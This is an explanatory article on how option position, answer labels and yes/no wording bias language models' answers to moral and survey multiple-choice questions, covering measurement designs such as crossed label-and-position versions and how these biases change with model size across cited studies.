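# Option-position and answer-label bias in language models' answers to moral multiple-choice questions, by model size

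## What are position and label bias, and why do they matter for moral questions?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Researchers often study which moral views a model expresses by giving it multiple-choice questions and recording the options it picks. The results can be misleading, because the model may pick an option for its place in the list (position bias) or for the letter or name in front of it (label bias), and the option's content may have little effect on the choice.

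In an invented example, a friend who has spent six years on a novel asks what you think of it, and you think it is bad. The prompt (the text the model receives) offers two options: A, tell her the truth; B, lie to spare her feelings. The model answers A. A researcher then swaps the options, so that lying comes first, as A, and telling the truth comes second, as B. The model answers A again. It has now recommended both honesty and lying in the same situation. If it had chosen based on content alone, it would have switched to B.

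Position bias is a tendency to choose an option because of where it appears, such as first or last, regardless of its label or content. Label bias is a tendency to choose an option because of its label, regardless of its position or content. Label bias toward the letter A is called "A-bias". The swap above cannot distinguish position bias from label bias, because option A was listed first both times. Distinguishing them requires other versions of the question, such as one that prints option B above option A. When a study does not separate the two, their combined effect is usually called selection bias. These tendencies are regularities in the output and imply nothing about what the model wants.

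The same dilemma can also take the form of two separate yes/no questions, one asking whether the model approves of telling the friend the truth and the other whether it opposes telling her the truth. A respondent who favours honesty answers yes to the first and no to the second. A model that answers no to both shows a yes/no bias. One possible cause is answer-word bias, a pull toward the word "yes" or "no" itself, but there are others. Huang (2026) points out in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* that a single "yes" combines a verdict on the question, a word, and that word's printed place among the options, so a changed answer could come from any of the three. Huang also warns against reading a pull toward "yes" as a wish to agree with the user, because the user expresses no view in these tests.

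The researcher wants to measure the model's stance, which is how strongly it favours honesty over the kind lie based on the content of the question rather than its form. This matters in practice because language models now screen content, give advice and grade the output of other models. Safety evaluations also often ask a model whether an action is acceptable and treat its one-word reply as its judgment. Huang argues that an audit that asks each question only once can pass or fail a system for reasons unrelated to its values.

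### The dilemma and the survey item

Most of the evidence comes from two kinds of question. The first is a dilemma with two possible actions, as in the case of the novel. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) introduced a large set of these, called MoralChoice, each with a short description of the situation. In 687 low-ambiguity items, one action is clearly better, and at least two of three human annotators had to agree that it was. For example, a driver nearing a pedestrian can slow down or run the person over. In 680 high-ambiguity items, neither action is clearly better. In one, a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks her child to help her die, and the child can refuse or assist. Some studies label the options with letters, and others use names such as "Case 1" and "Case 2". Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models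 in moral judgements*, found that replacing such names with letters was enough to change a model's choices about whom a self-driving car should spare.

The second kind is the survey item, a question followed by several labelled answers. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses one from the Pew Research Center's opinion polls about how important having children is for a woman to live a fulfilling life. The options are "essential", "important, but not essential" and "not important". Because these answers form a scale, which would read oddly if shuffled, researchers testing for order effects usually reverse them.

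Much of what researchers know about the effects of answer letters and positions comes from survey questions that are not about morality. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) used 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a census questionnaire on topics such as sex, schooling and health insurance. They then repeated their main comparisons between models and human populations on opinion and values surveys, with similar results. Such work shows how the lettered format affects a model's answers, but separate experiments are needed to test whether it has the same effect on moral dilemmas.

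### Model size and training

Model size usually means parameter count, the number of weights adjusted in training. An 8B model has eight billion parameters. The 43 models in the census study range from 110 million to 175 billion. Developers of the most widely used systems often do not publish this number. When Scherrer and colleagues sorted 28 models by size, they had to use outside estimates for several and list others, including GPT-4, as "unknown".

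Differences in training can also easily be mistaken for effects of size. A base model is trained only to predict text, while a chat model is trained further to follow instructions and please users. This often involves reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate answers and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. A small base model and a large chat model differ in both size and training, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of either. Model families that come in several sizes, with base and chat versions of each, are more useful. Tjuatja and colleagues, for example, could compare base and chat versions of Meta's Llama 2 at 7B, 13B and 70B.

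### Two ways of reading an answer

Before it writes anything, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). The first way of reading an answer uses these probabilities directly. The researcher ends the prompt with "Answer:", looks up the probabilities of "A", "B" and so on as the next token, discards all other tokens, and rescales the letters' probabilities to add up to one. Suppose that in the case of the novel, "A" gets 0.30, "B" gets 0.20, and the remaining 0.50 goes to words such as "I" or "Sure". The researcher then reports 60 percent for honesty and 40 percent for the lie.

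The second way is to let the model write a reply and then work out which option the reply supports. Scherrer and colleagues drew ten replies for each version of a high-ambiguity question and five for each version of a low-ambiguity one, then used rules to match the replies to actions. They could not rely on token probabilities because several commercial services did not provide them. Replies can also be hard to classify. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) found in *My Answer is C* that simple text matching classified only 55 percent of replies to opinion questions correctly, so they had to train a separate classifier, which reached 99 percent.

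Base models follow instructions poorly, as *Look at the Text* (2024) explains, and what they write after a multiple-choice question is often impossible to interpret, so the first method, ranking the options by probability, made sense for them. A chat model, however, may open with a pleasantry or decline to answer, and then the probabilities of the option letters describe a reply the model would not have given.

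Wang and colleagues gave six chat models 414 opinion questions, each in ten shuffled orders, and measured how often the most probable answer letter differed from the written answer. For the chat versions of Llama 2, the two differed in 66.2 percent of cases at 7B and 13.3 percent at 70B. Refusals explain much of this, since the 7B model declined about half the questions and the 70B model fewer than a tenth, but many mismatches didn't involve refusals. The most probable letter also changed easily with the instructions. When the instructions included a dummy example ending in "Answer: C", C was the 70B model's most probable letter about 85 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent under a plain instruction to start with a letter. The written answers remained more evenly spread across the options.

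The choice of reading also affects claims about model size. Wang and colleagues measured how much each model's answers varied over the ten orders, using entropy (lower means steadier). Under their loosest instruction, Llama 2 chat's entropy on the token reading fell from 1.19 at 7B to 0.62 at 70B, which looks like a large gain in steadiness. Its written answers showed no gain, with entropy of 0.41 at 7B and 0.43 at 70B. Refusals may partly explain the small model's low entropy on written answers, since a model that declines in every order is perfectly consistent. Still, the same models on the same questions show a clear size trend under one reading and none under the other, so a result about size means little unless we know which reading produced it.

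### Why moral questions hide the problem

On exam questions, researchers can detect this bias through changes in a model's score. If a model can identify Canberra as the capital of Australia but favors the letter A, moving Canberra from A to D lowers its score. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka measured order effects this way, as gaps in performance between orderings. In a moral dilemma, a thoughtful person might choose either "tell her the truth" or "lie to spare her", so neither answer looks like an error, and a preference for the first option listed can be mistaken for a moral view. Tjuatja and colleagues make the same point about opinion surveys, where they can record that an answer changed but have no correct answer to compare it with.

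Researchers often use human opinion in place of an answer key. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models and found that existing evaluations focus primarily on whether models match human judgments. That comparison helps with the pedestrian and the driver, but less with the dying mother, because people disagree about her case and a biased model can agree with people by accident. In the census study, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, could seem to represent a population with far too many women if the researcher reversed the answers to the question about sex, and one with far too few in the standard order. That result is easy to dismiss because the true proportions are common knowledge, but a similar result about honesty or assisted dying would be much harder to dismiss.

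Moral questions are also more often close calls, where a small position bias can change the answer. Suppose a model would recommend honesty about the novel in 55 of 100 runs if all effects of form were cancelled out, and that coming first adds ten runs to either option. Honesty then wins 65 to 35 when it comes first and loses 45 to 55 when it comes second, so the majority verdict reverses. If the model would instead recommend honesty in 85 of 100 runs, the same bias moves the count between 95 and 75, and honesty wins in either position.

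There is some evidence that models behave like this. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka attributed order effects to questions on which the model is uncertain between its top choices, as *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) reports. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) found that changing the question type in the MoralChoice dilemmas did not change most models' answers to low-ambiguity items, but made their answers to high-ambiguity items markedly less consistent. That experiment varied the form of the whole question, so it is only indirect evidence about option order. In opinion polls, however, Tjuatja and colleagues found that models' answers were unlikely to shift significantly on questions the models were initially uncertain about, though their tests pooled several kinds of change, including option order. The reasoning about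 close calls is sound, but how often models behave this way probably depends on the material.

Option order can change a model's answers to individual questions while barely changing its overall score. The Korean study used a benchmark of social bias in which a model can either answer a question or choose an "unknown" option, and it scored every item with the options in each of three rotated orders. The model chose "unknown" in 92.6 percent of cases when that option came first and in a little over 95 percent when it came second or third. Using a single fixed order misstated the overall rate by only 0.21 percentage points. But on 7.8 percent of the items, the model switched between answering and choosing "unknown" when only the order changed. This item-level rate matters more than the overall error to someone who asks the model one question and acts on the reply.

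### Order effects in people

The order of options also shifts people's answers in surveys, and the direction depends largely on the medium. People who read a printed list tend to favour early options (a primacy effect), while people who hear the list tend to favour late ones (a recency effect). *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally* (Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues, 2007) pooled 548 experiments from Gallup telephone polls, each with two options read aloud in either order. About 19 percent showed a significant recency effect and under 2 percent a significant primacy effect. The average shift was about two percentage points, and it was larger when the question was hard to follow. The paper tested the theory that the second option interrupts listeners' thinking about the first, so they give more favourable attention to the second.

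No part of that account obviously applies to a program that receives the whole question as text, and *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cautions against borrowing the human explanation. The measured effects also differ. Tjuatja and colleagues tested nine models on five known human response biases, including option order, and none matched the human pattern on all five. Every model's answers also shifted significantly in response to changes that don't affect people's answers, such as scrambled letters within words. Human primacy is a preference for whatever comes first, but Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that the models they tested still substantially favored the letter A when the option labeled A could appear anywhere in the list.

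## How can the pulls toward a label, a place and a word be measured separately?

Swapping two option texts, as in the case of the novel, cannot separate label bias from position bias, because each text's label and place change together. *PageRecall* (2026), a study of question answering over research papers, has the same problem. Its system answered A 8 times, B 8 times, C 12 times and D 22 times over 50 questions, although the correct answers were probably spread about evenly across the four letters. D was always the last option, so a pull toward the letter and a pull toward the last place would have produced the same counts.

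A paper with "position bias" in its title may therefore also be measuring label bias. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) moved the correct answer of every exam question to one of four places but kept the labels in alphabetical order, so the first option was always "(A)". It therefore measured selection bias, which combines the pulls toward the label and the place. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) used a similar design and found that some models avoided option D, but acknowledged that the design could not separate the effect of the letter from that of the place.

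### Four versions of one dilemma

To separate the pull of the letter from the pull of the place, a researcher has to vary the two independently. With two options this takes four versions of the question, and two of them look slightly odd because B comes above A. Suppose the researcher asks about the novel many times in each version and records how often the model chooses the lie. The numbers here are invented.

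| Label of the lie | Lie comes first | Lie comes second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

The plain swap uses only two of these cells, 0.80 (A, first) and 0.40 (B, second). They differ by 0.40, but the swap can't show whether the label or the place causes the difference. With all four cells, the researcher can average over places. The model then chooses the lie 0.75 of the time under A and 0.45 under B, a label effect of 0.30. Averaging over labels instead gives 0.65 in first place and 0.55 in second, a place effect of 0.10. The mean of all four cells, 0.60, is how often the model chooses the lie when each option has had each label and each place equally often.

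The two effects add up to 0.40, the gap in the plain swap. They always add up to that gap because the swap changes both features together, so opposite pulls can cancel. If the label A raised the lie's chances by 0.30 and first place lowered them by 0.30, the lie's chances would be 0.60 in both versions of the plain swap, and the model would look unbiased. In the other two cells, they would be 0.90 (A, second) and 0.30 (B, first).

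In *Unveiling Selection Biases*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2024) ran these comparisons on six chat models and six sets of exam-style questions. In one test, they reversed the letters and left the option texts in place. In another, they reversed the whole list, keeping each letter attached to its text. In a third, they kept the letters in alphabetical order and reversed the texts. They measured the fluctuation rate, which is the share of questions on which the model chooses a different option text in the two versions of the question.

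Their results on Winogrande, a commonsense test with two options per question, show how much the plain swap can conceal. It changed the answers of the 7B Llama 2 chat model on 100 percent of questions and those of the 13B model on 99.6 percent, so the two models look alike. But changing only the letters altered 4 percent of the 7B model's answers and 89 percent of the 13B model's, while changing only the order altered 97 percent and 4 percent. The smaller model was choosing almost entirely by place and the larger one almost entirely by letter. (Both scored slightly below 50 percent, about what a coin would get.)

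Cancellation also seems to occur in practice. On HellaSwag, another commonsense test, the 70B Llama 2 chat model changed 53 percent of its answers when only the letters moved, 51 percent when only the order did, and 28 percent when both did. For the study's three commercial models, though, changing both produced the highest rate in 11 of 18 cases, which suggests that their pulls more often worked in the same direction. The fluctuation rate doesn't show which option a model favors, so a model that always picks A would score the same as one that always picks B.

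Averages over the cells can still hide an interaction. If the four cells had been 0.80, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.40, in the same order, the label and place effects would again come to 0.30 and 0.10, but place would matter only when the lie was labelled A. A careful study therefore reports the cells, or the interaction, along with the averages.

### The A-bias formula

Survey questions often have more than two options, and no single option serves as a natural reference. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues ask instead how often the model picks the letter A when the answer texts appear in random order:

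A-bias = P("A") − 1/k

Here k is the number of options and P("A") is the probability of the letter A, averaged over the orders. Random ordering puts every text under A equally often, so a model that responds only to content will choose A one time in k, whatever its opinions are. A positive score means the model chooses A more than one time in k. A model that always answers A scores 0.5 on a question with two options and 0.8 on one with five, so comparisons between surveys need to account for the number of options.

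In their main experiment, the option labelled A always came first, so the formula also measured the pull of first place. In the four cells, when A is always first, the model chooses A 0.80 of the time if A is the lie and 0.60 of the time if A is honesty. The average is 0.70, so the A-bias is 0.20. If letters and places vary independently, the average falls to 0.65 and the A-bias to 0.15. These two scores are half the plain-swap gap and half the label effect, respectively, because A-bias measures the distance from an even split, while the label effect measures the distance between A and B. Comparisons across papers need to account for this factor of two.

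In a follow-up experiment on fewer models, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues randomised the letters as well as the order. A question with two answers has four possible layouts, but one with four answers has 576 (24 orders times 24 ways of assigning the letters), so they sampled layouts at random and collected 3,000 answer distributions for each model and question. They then used chi-square tests to check, separately for letters and places, whether the answers departed from an even split by more than chance would explain.

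### Stance and pull from the same pair

Huang puts the logic of the four cells into two short formulas that work for any formal feature of a question. The researcher first picks one course of action as the reference, say the lie, and one side of the feature, say the label A. Then p₊ is the chance that the model favours the lie when the lie has the label A, and p₋ is the chance that it favours the lie when the lie has the label B. From this flip pair come two quantities:

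z = p₊ + p₋ − 1

b = p₊ − p₋

The sum, z, estimates the stance, because a pull that raises p₊ and lowers p₋ by the same amount cancels out. The difference, b, estimates the pull, because a preference for the lie raises both terms equally and cancels out. Both z and b run from −1 to 1. In the example, p₊ is 0.75 and p₋ is 0.45 for the label, so z is 0.20 and b is 0.30. For place, p₊ is 0.65 and p₋ is 0.55, so z is again 0.20 and b is 0.10. A z of 0.20 is the overall mean of 0.60, rescaled so that an even split is zero.

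The measured bias does not depend on which course of action is the reference. If honesty had been the reference, z would be −0.20 and both values of b would stay the same. Researchers can therefore measure the bias without deciding which course of action is right.

The pairing matters, and it is easy to get wrong with yes/no questions. Suppose a model firmly prefers honesty and has no bias. It answers "yes" 90 percent of the time when asked whether it approves of telling the friend the truth, and "no" 90 percent of the time when asked whether it opposes telling her the truth. These two answers are the correct pair because both favour honesty, and they give b = 0 and z = 0.80. A researcher who compared "yes" with "yes" would subtract 0.10 from 0.90 and report a bias of 0.80 for an unbiased model.

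Repeating a question thousands of times makes each estimate for that dilemma more precise, but it doesn't show whether the same pull appears in other dilemmas. Huang made 1.35 million calls to the models but calculated the margins of error by resampling the dilemmas, and no comparison included more than 18 of them.

### Separating the word from its place

In yes/no questions, the answer word and its place are also linked, because the instruction usually prints "yes" before "no". Huang's prompts separate the two by offering "yes or no" in some cases and "no or yes" in others. Half the prompts ask whether the model approves of an action, and the other half change only the verb, to ask whether it opposes the action. Both answer orders appear in each half.

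The example of the novel, again with invented numbers, illustrates the method. Each cell gives the chance of the answer that favours honesty, which is "yes" in the approve column and "no" in the oppose column.

| Printed order | Approve of honesty? | Oppose honesty? | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes or no | 0.50 | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| no or yes | 0.40 | 0.80 | −0.40 |

Each difference is a value of b, and a negative value means a pull toward answering "no". If d₁ is the difference with "yes" first and d₂ the difference with "no" first, then:

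word = (d₁ + d₂) / 2

position = (d₁ − d₂) / 2

A pull toward the word "no" shifts both rows in the same direction, so averaging the rows preserves it. A pull toward first place favours "yes" in the top row and "no" in the bottom row, so averaging cancels it and only subtracting the rows preserves it. Here the word term is −0.30 and the position term is +0.10. Always printing "yes" first would have given −0.20, understating the pull toward "no" by a third.

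### Separating the word from the verdict

The word term still combines two possible causes. In a yes/no question, "yes" always expresses the affirmative verdict, so reordering the options cannot separate a bias toward the word itself from a bias toward affirming what the question asks about (verdict attachment). If a model is biased toward the affirmative verdict but against the word "yes", the two biases can cancel and leave a word term near zero.

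Huang removes the word from the reply. The prompt asks for a single letter, with A standing for yes and B for no, or the other way round. Each question has eight versions, which combine two verbs (approve and oppose), two meanings of the letters and two printed orders. Suppose that, averaged over letters and orders, a model favours honesty 70% of the time when asked whether it approves of it and 50% of the time when asked whether it opposes it. Each letter and each place stood for yes and no equally often, so the difference of 20 percentage points reflects a pull toward the affirmative verdict. Huang found sizeable pulls of this kind in several recent models whose ordinary yes/no contrast was close to zero.

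This measurement depends on "approve" and "oppose" being exact opposites, which they may not be. Someone with no settled view about the novel could sensibly answer no to both questions, and Huang acknowledges that forced yes/no answers cannot fully distinguish neutrality from inconsistency. Even when the model answers with letters, the words still appear in the prompt, which has to explain which letter means "yes".

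One way to test the assumption is to replace the single verb with a pair of whole questions, such as "Would you tell her the truth?" and "Would you lie to spare her feelings?", so that "yes" favours honesty in one and the lie in the other. When Huang did this for the model with the largest verdict attachment, its score fell from 0.42 to between 0.07 and 0.13, too small to distinguish from zero. The 0.42 score depended heavily on the approve/oppose wording, and a verdict attachment found with one pair of verbs may not carry over to other ways of asking.

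### Accuracy gaps on exam questions

On exam questions, a simpler measure is how much a model's score changes when the correct answers move. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, moved every correct answer to the same letter in MMLU, a large set of exam questions with four options each. The 30B model from Meta's first Llama family scored 53.1 percent with the answers in their original places, 68.2 percent when every correct answer was A, and 41.2 percent when every correct answer was D. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 67.2 percent with the answers in their original places, 74.2 percent when they were all C, and 60.9 percent when they were all D. The Llama model trailed GPT-3.5 Turbo by 14 points with the original order but scored higher than it when every correct answer was A.

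Zheng and colleagues summarize such gaps in one number, the standard deviation of recall across the answer letters. Recall for a letter is the share of questions with the correct answer at that letter that the model gets right. A model with no selection bias scores close to zero. Counting how often the model answers "A" would be less reliable, since A might be the correct answer more often.

Like the plain swap, this measure mixes the effects of letter and place when the letters run in their usual order. Zheng and colleagues therefore shuffled the letters, so that B could label an option in any position. In a separate test, they removed the letters and had the model choose among the option texts directly. If the imbalance came from place, shuffling the letters should have evened out the recalls, while removing them should have made little difference.

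Zheng and colleagues found the reverse. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, the spread of recalls was 5.5 percentage points with normal labels, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 with no letters. Across all 20 models, removing the letters reduced the spread on the same questions by an average of 6.4 points. The researchers concluded that label bias was the main cause and that position bias was less regular, varying with the model and the task. Removing the letters cut the spread from 17.4 to 2.6 points for the first-generation Llama at 13B, but only from 8.5 to 7.0 at 30B, and raised it from 7.5 to 9.6 for the 13B Llama 2. That rise could mean that the pulls toward a label and a position had partly cancelled each other out.

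Removing the letters is a less clean test than crossing them, because it also changes the task. With letters, the researchers compared the probabilities of A, B, C and D. Without them, they compared the probabilities that the open models assigned to each option's full text, adjusted for length. Average accuracy fell by 2.1 points on MMLU and by 7.0 on another test. Some of the change in the recalls may come from the different scoring method.

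### Is the label always the stronger pull?

Later results from Wei and colleagues complicate the 2023 finding. The three commercial models they tested, PaLM 2, Gemini Pro and GPT-3.5, were more sensitive to order than to labels in 17 of 18 comparisons. On MMLU, changing only the letters altered 24 percent of GPT-3.5's answers, while changing only the order altered 31 percent. The two studies used different versions of GPT-3.5, but the difference in their measures may also explain part of the disagreement. The spread of recalls captures only a consistent lean toward some letters, whereas the fluctuation rate counts every changed answer, including changes that favour first place on one question and last place on the next. A model can therefore be very sensitive to order without favouring any place overall.

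On the census questions, the follow-up experiment by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues produced results consistent with those of Zheng and colleagues. Significant label bias appeared more often than significant position bias, and the pull toward A was usually stronger than the pull toward the first position. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspected that A attracts models because it often begins English sentences. To check, they replaced the label B with I, which begins sentences even more often, and small models then favoured I over A.

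They also tried labels such as R, S and N, whose frequencies in written English are more similar. Label bias became somewhat less common, but position bias increased substantially. The size of each pull therefore depends on what else is in the prompt. A split of 0.30 for the label and 0.10 for the place describes a model's behaviour with the labels A and B, and could be quite different with other labels.

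### When no answer is correct

The accuracy-gap calculation also works for the novel dilemma, with the lie in place of the correct answer. The researcher measures how often the model picks the lie at A and at B, and b is the difference between the two rates.

Without an answer key, however, it is hard to know whether the content had any influence. On an exam with four options per question, a model that picks at random has no selection bias, but its score of about 25 percent shows that it is guessing. On a dilemma with two options, the same model has p₊ = p₋ = 0.50, and both z and b are zero. A model that compares honesty with kindness and favors neither would produce the same values. A model that always answers A also has a z of zero, but its b is 1, which distinguishes it from the other two.

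One approach is to remove the content from the questions. Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, built NonsenseQA, a set of nonsense questions that give a model only their form to go by. They found that models relied to varying degrees on an answer's position, its label, and the pattern of correct answers in any worked examples in the prompt. Such questions isolate these pulls from the effect of content, but they don't show how much the pulls would change a model's answers when it would otherwise favor an option for its content.

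Huang instead measures stance a second time, without offering two options. Each prompt asks the model to rate one course of action, for example how morally acceptable it is on a scale from 0 to 10. Each course gets 12 prompts, which vary in wording, scale length and what the ends of the scale mean. Huang converts the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and subtracts the average for one course from the average for the other. The result, θ, ranges from −1 to 1. If a model picks at random, its ratings should not rank the dilemmas consistently from one set of prompts to another. A model with a balanced view of the novel should rate honesty and the lie about equally each time and still take clear sides on other dilemmas. The form of a rating question can also affect the ratings, so Huang reports how much the estimated stance varies across forms.

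## Do larger models lean less on labels and positions in surveys and exam questions?

Larger models usually show less selection bias than very small ones. Above a few billion parameters, the decline is uneven and is clearer for position bias than for label bias. The first broad evidence came from the census study by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, which tested models that differed in size by a factor of more than a thousand.

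### Survey questions

The first analysis measured how evenly each model spread its answers over the options. Americans split almost evenly on the census question about sex, while most answer "no" when asked whether they have given birth in the past 12 months. A model whose answers resembled the population's would show the same contrast, but each model's answers were about equally spread on both questions. The spread differed much more between models than between questions, and it rose roughly in line with the logarithm of model size, whatever the question.

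Normalised entropy, the measure of spread used, is 1 for an even split and 0 for a model that always gives the same answer. On a question with two options, a model that answers A 95 percent of the time scores 0.29, and one that answers A 60 percent of the time scores 0.97. A weaker bias toward A can therefore raise the entropy a lot even if the question's content influences the answer no more than before.

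Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues concluded that differences in A-bias mostly explained why entropy rose with model size. All the models had substantial A-bias, but it was particularly strong in those with a few billion parameters or fewer, which often gave nearly the same letter every time. When the researchers averaged the base models' answers over option orders, entropy no longer rose with size.

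Models trained further to follow instructions or to satisfy human raters had about as much A-bias as base models. This makes it less likely that chat training explains the gap between small and large models.

The follow-up experiment, which randomised answer labels and positions separately, covered the GPT-2, GPT-Neo, MPT, Pythia and Llama models. Label bias and position bias were both less common in the larger models, but position bias fell more, and label bias remained very common at every size. The tests could detect small departures from an even split, so a model can have a statistically significant bias on most questions without having a strong one. The preference for the label A exceeded the preference for the first position most clearly in models with less than a few billion parameters.

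The fall in position bias also depended on which letters labeled the options. With the labels R, S and N, position bias was significant on most questions for models of every size, so the larger models' improvement with A and B may not extend to other labels, such as "Case 1" and "Case 2".

The overall pattern held under eight changes to the prompt, including a chat format, an interview format and a sentence naming the survey, although the researchers tested these only on models with publicly available weights. A bigger limitation is that they read every answer from the probabilities of the option letters. When Wang and colleagues measured Llama 2 chat that way, larger models were much steadier, but the models' written replies showed no gain with size. The survey result is therefore good evidence about the letter probabilities of small and large models, but weaker evidence about the replies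 a chat user would see.

### Three sizes of one model

Wei and colleagues compared three sizes of the Llama 2 chat model on exam-style questions, using the models' written replies. They counted changed answers and also recorded how often each model chose each letter when the options were in their original order. These letter counts measure selection bias, because A was always the first option.

On HellaSwag, where A was correct about 25 percent of the time, the 7B model chose A 0.05 percent of the time, the 13B model 1.17 percent and the 70B model 11.36 percent. So a small model can avoid a label as strongly as it can favour one. By the A-bias formula, the 7B model would score about −0.25, the lowest possible value for a question with four options. The other five tests show how much the direction of the bias can vary.

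| Test | A is correct (%) | 7B chose A (%) | 13B chose A (%) | 70B chose A (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 25.0 | 0.05 | 1.2 | 11.4 |
| ARC | 22.6 | 57.4 | 1.4 | 7.2 |
| OpenBookQA | 27.6 | 69.2 | 1.0 | 8.0 |
| MMLU | 23.0 | 47.8 | 10.7 | 11.3 |
| MathQA | 20.8 | 38.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Winogrande | 49.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 100.0 |

The 7B model that almost never chose A on HellaSwag chose it far too often on two science tests, ARC and OpenBookQA. The larger models mostly chose A too rarely, whereas Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found a pull toward A in models of every size. The two studies used different questions, prompts and ways of reading the answers, any of which could explain the disagreement.

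On the first four tests in the table, the share of A answers moved closer to the share of questions where A was correct with each increase in model size, though the last change on MMLU was tiny. This pattern did not hold on MathQA or Winogrande. The 70B model answered C on 75 percent of the MathQA questions. On Winogrande it always chose A, while both smaller models chose B more than 99 percent of the time.

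On those two tests, the 70B model scored close to chance, with about 24 percent correct on MathQA's five options and 48 percent on Winogrande's two. It scored between 45 and 64 percent on the other four. The lean therefore shrank on the four tests that the larger model could partly answer and persisted on the other two. Six tests and three models are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern suggests that larger models lean less partly because they can answer more of the questions.

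In the plain swap, the share of MMLU answers that changed fell with model size, from 75 percent for the 7B model to 55 percent for the 13B model and 43 percent for the 70B model. But when only the letters moved, the rates were 52, 39 and 55 percent, and when only the order changed, they were 66, 39 and 50 percent. The 70B model was more sensitive than the 13B model to each change on its own, but changed fewer answers in the plain swap because the two effects partly cancelled, as they did on HellaSwag.

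The 70B model had a lower rate than the 7B model for order alone in five of the six tests, and for letters alone in three. This fits the survey finding that position bias falls more with size than label bias does, although the 13B model often had lower rates than the 70B model for both.

### From 1.7 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters

In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026), Li and colleagues tested eight models newer than Llama 2, which dates from 2023. Five were from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, with between 1.7 billion and 235 billion parameters. The others were DeepSeek-V3.2 (685 billion), DeepSeek-V4 (1.6 trillion) and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, whose size is not public. Using about 14,000 MMLU questions, they measured selection bias as the gap in percentage points between a model's accuracy when the correct answers were at the letter where it scored highest and its accuracy when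 they were at the letter where it scored lowest.

The model either answered directly or first received the instruction "Let's think step by step", and each version came with or without five worked examples, for a total of four prompts.

| Model | Direct | Direct, with examples | Step by step | Step by step, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
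| Qwen3-30B (mixture of experts) | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B (mixture of experts) | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (685B) | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 (1.6T) | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 (size unpublished) | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

Li and colleagues conclude that "scaling up model size can significantly mitigate this issue". The smallest model's results support this conclusion, since its gap was the largest in the first three columns. With worked examples and direct answers, its accuracy fell by 56.9 points when the correct answer moved from A to B.

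For direct answers, the gap did not fall steadily with size above 8 billion parameters. It was 6.6 points at 8B, 7.8 at 32B and 12.1 at 235B. DeepSeek-V4 is about 200 times larger than the 8B model but had a wider gap, at 8.1 points. Differences of several points are unlikely to be due to chance, because each accuracy is based on about 14,000 questions and has a standard error of less than half a point. The larger of the two DeepSeek models had the wider gap, although the two also belong to different generations.

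Comparing the models by size is difficult partly because size can be measured in more than one way. Two of the Qwen3 models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters to produce each token. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* lists 22 billion active parameters for the 235B model. By that count it belongs between the 8B and 32B models, but its gap with direct answers was wider than either of theirs.

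The worked examples also affected models very differently. They more than doubled the 30B model's gap and raised DeepSeek-V3.2's from 1.6 to 10.1 points, but cut the 32B model's by more than half. Li and colleagues note that examples can introduce their own bias, for instance if their correct answers are spread unevenly across the letters. They call the examples' effect on DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-5.2 marginal. That holds for direct answers, but adding examples to the step-by-step instruction raised GPT-5.2's gap from 3.6 to 8.1 points, the widest in that column.

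Comparing Qwen, DeepSeek and OpenAI models also mixes size with other differences between developers. *SCOPE* (2025) reports how often eight model versions selected each option. On questions with four options, the ChatGPT and Llama models and Gemini 1.5 Flash chose the first option most often, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro leaned markedly toward the third. A model that favours the third option could have a low A-bias and still be strongly biased. If the larger models happen to come from a developer whose models favour a middle option, a measure of bias toward A will fall with size even if size has no effect.

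The accuracy gap does not have that problem because it compares all four letters, but it cannot show whether DeepSeek-V4 differs from Qwen3-8B because of its parameter count, training data or later date. The table's cleanest size comparison is among the three Qwen3 models that are not mixtures of experts. With direct answers, their gap fell by more than half from 1.7B to 8B, then rose slightly at 32B.

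### Step-by-step answers and other languages

The effect of size is clearer when the models reason before answering. With the step-by-step instruction and no examples, the gap shrank with each larger Qwen3 model, from 5.1 points at 1.7B to 2.7 at 235B, and it was 1.5 points for DeepSeek-V4. Some of the drops, such as the one from 2.9 to 2.7, are too small to mean much, but the overall trend matches the claim by Li and colleagues.

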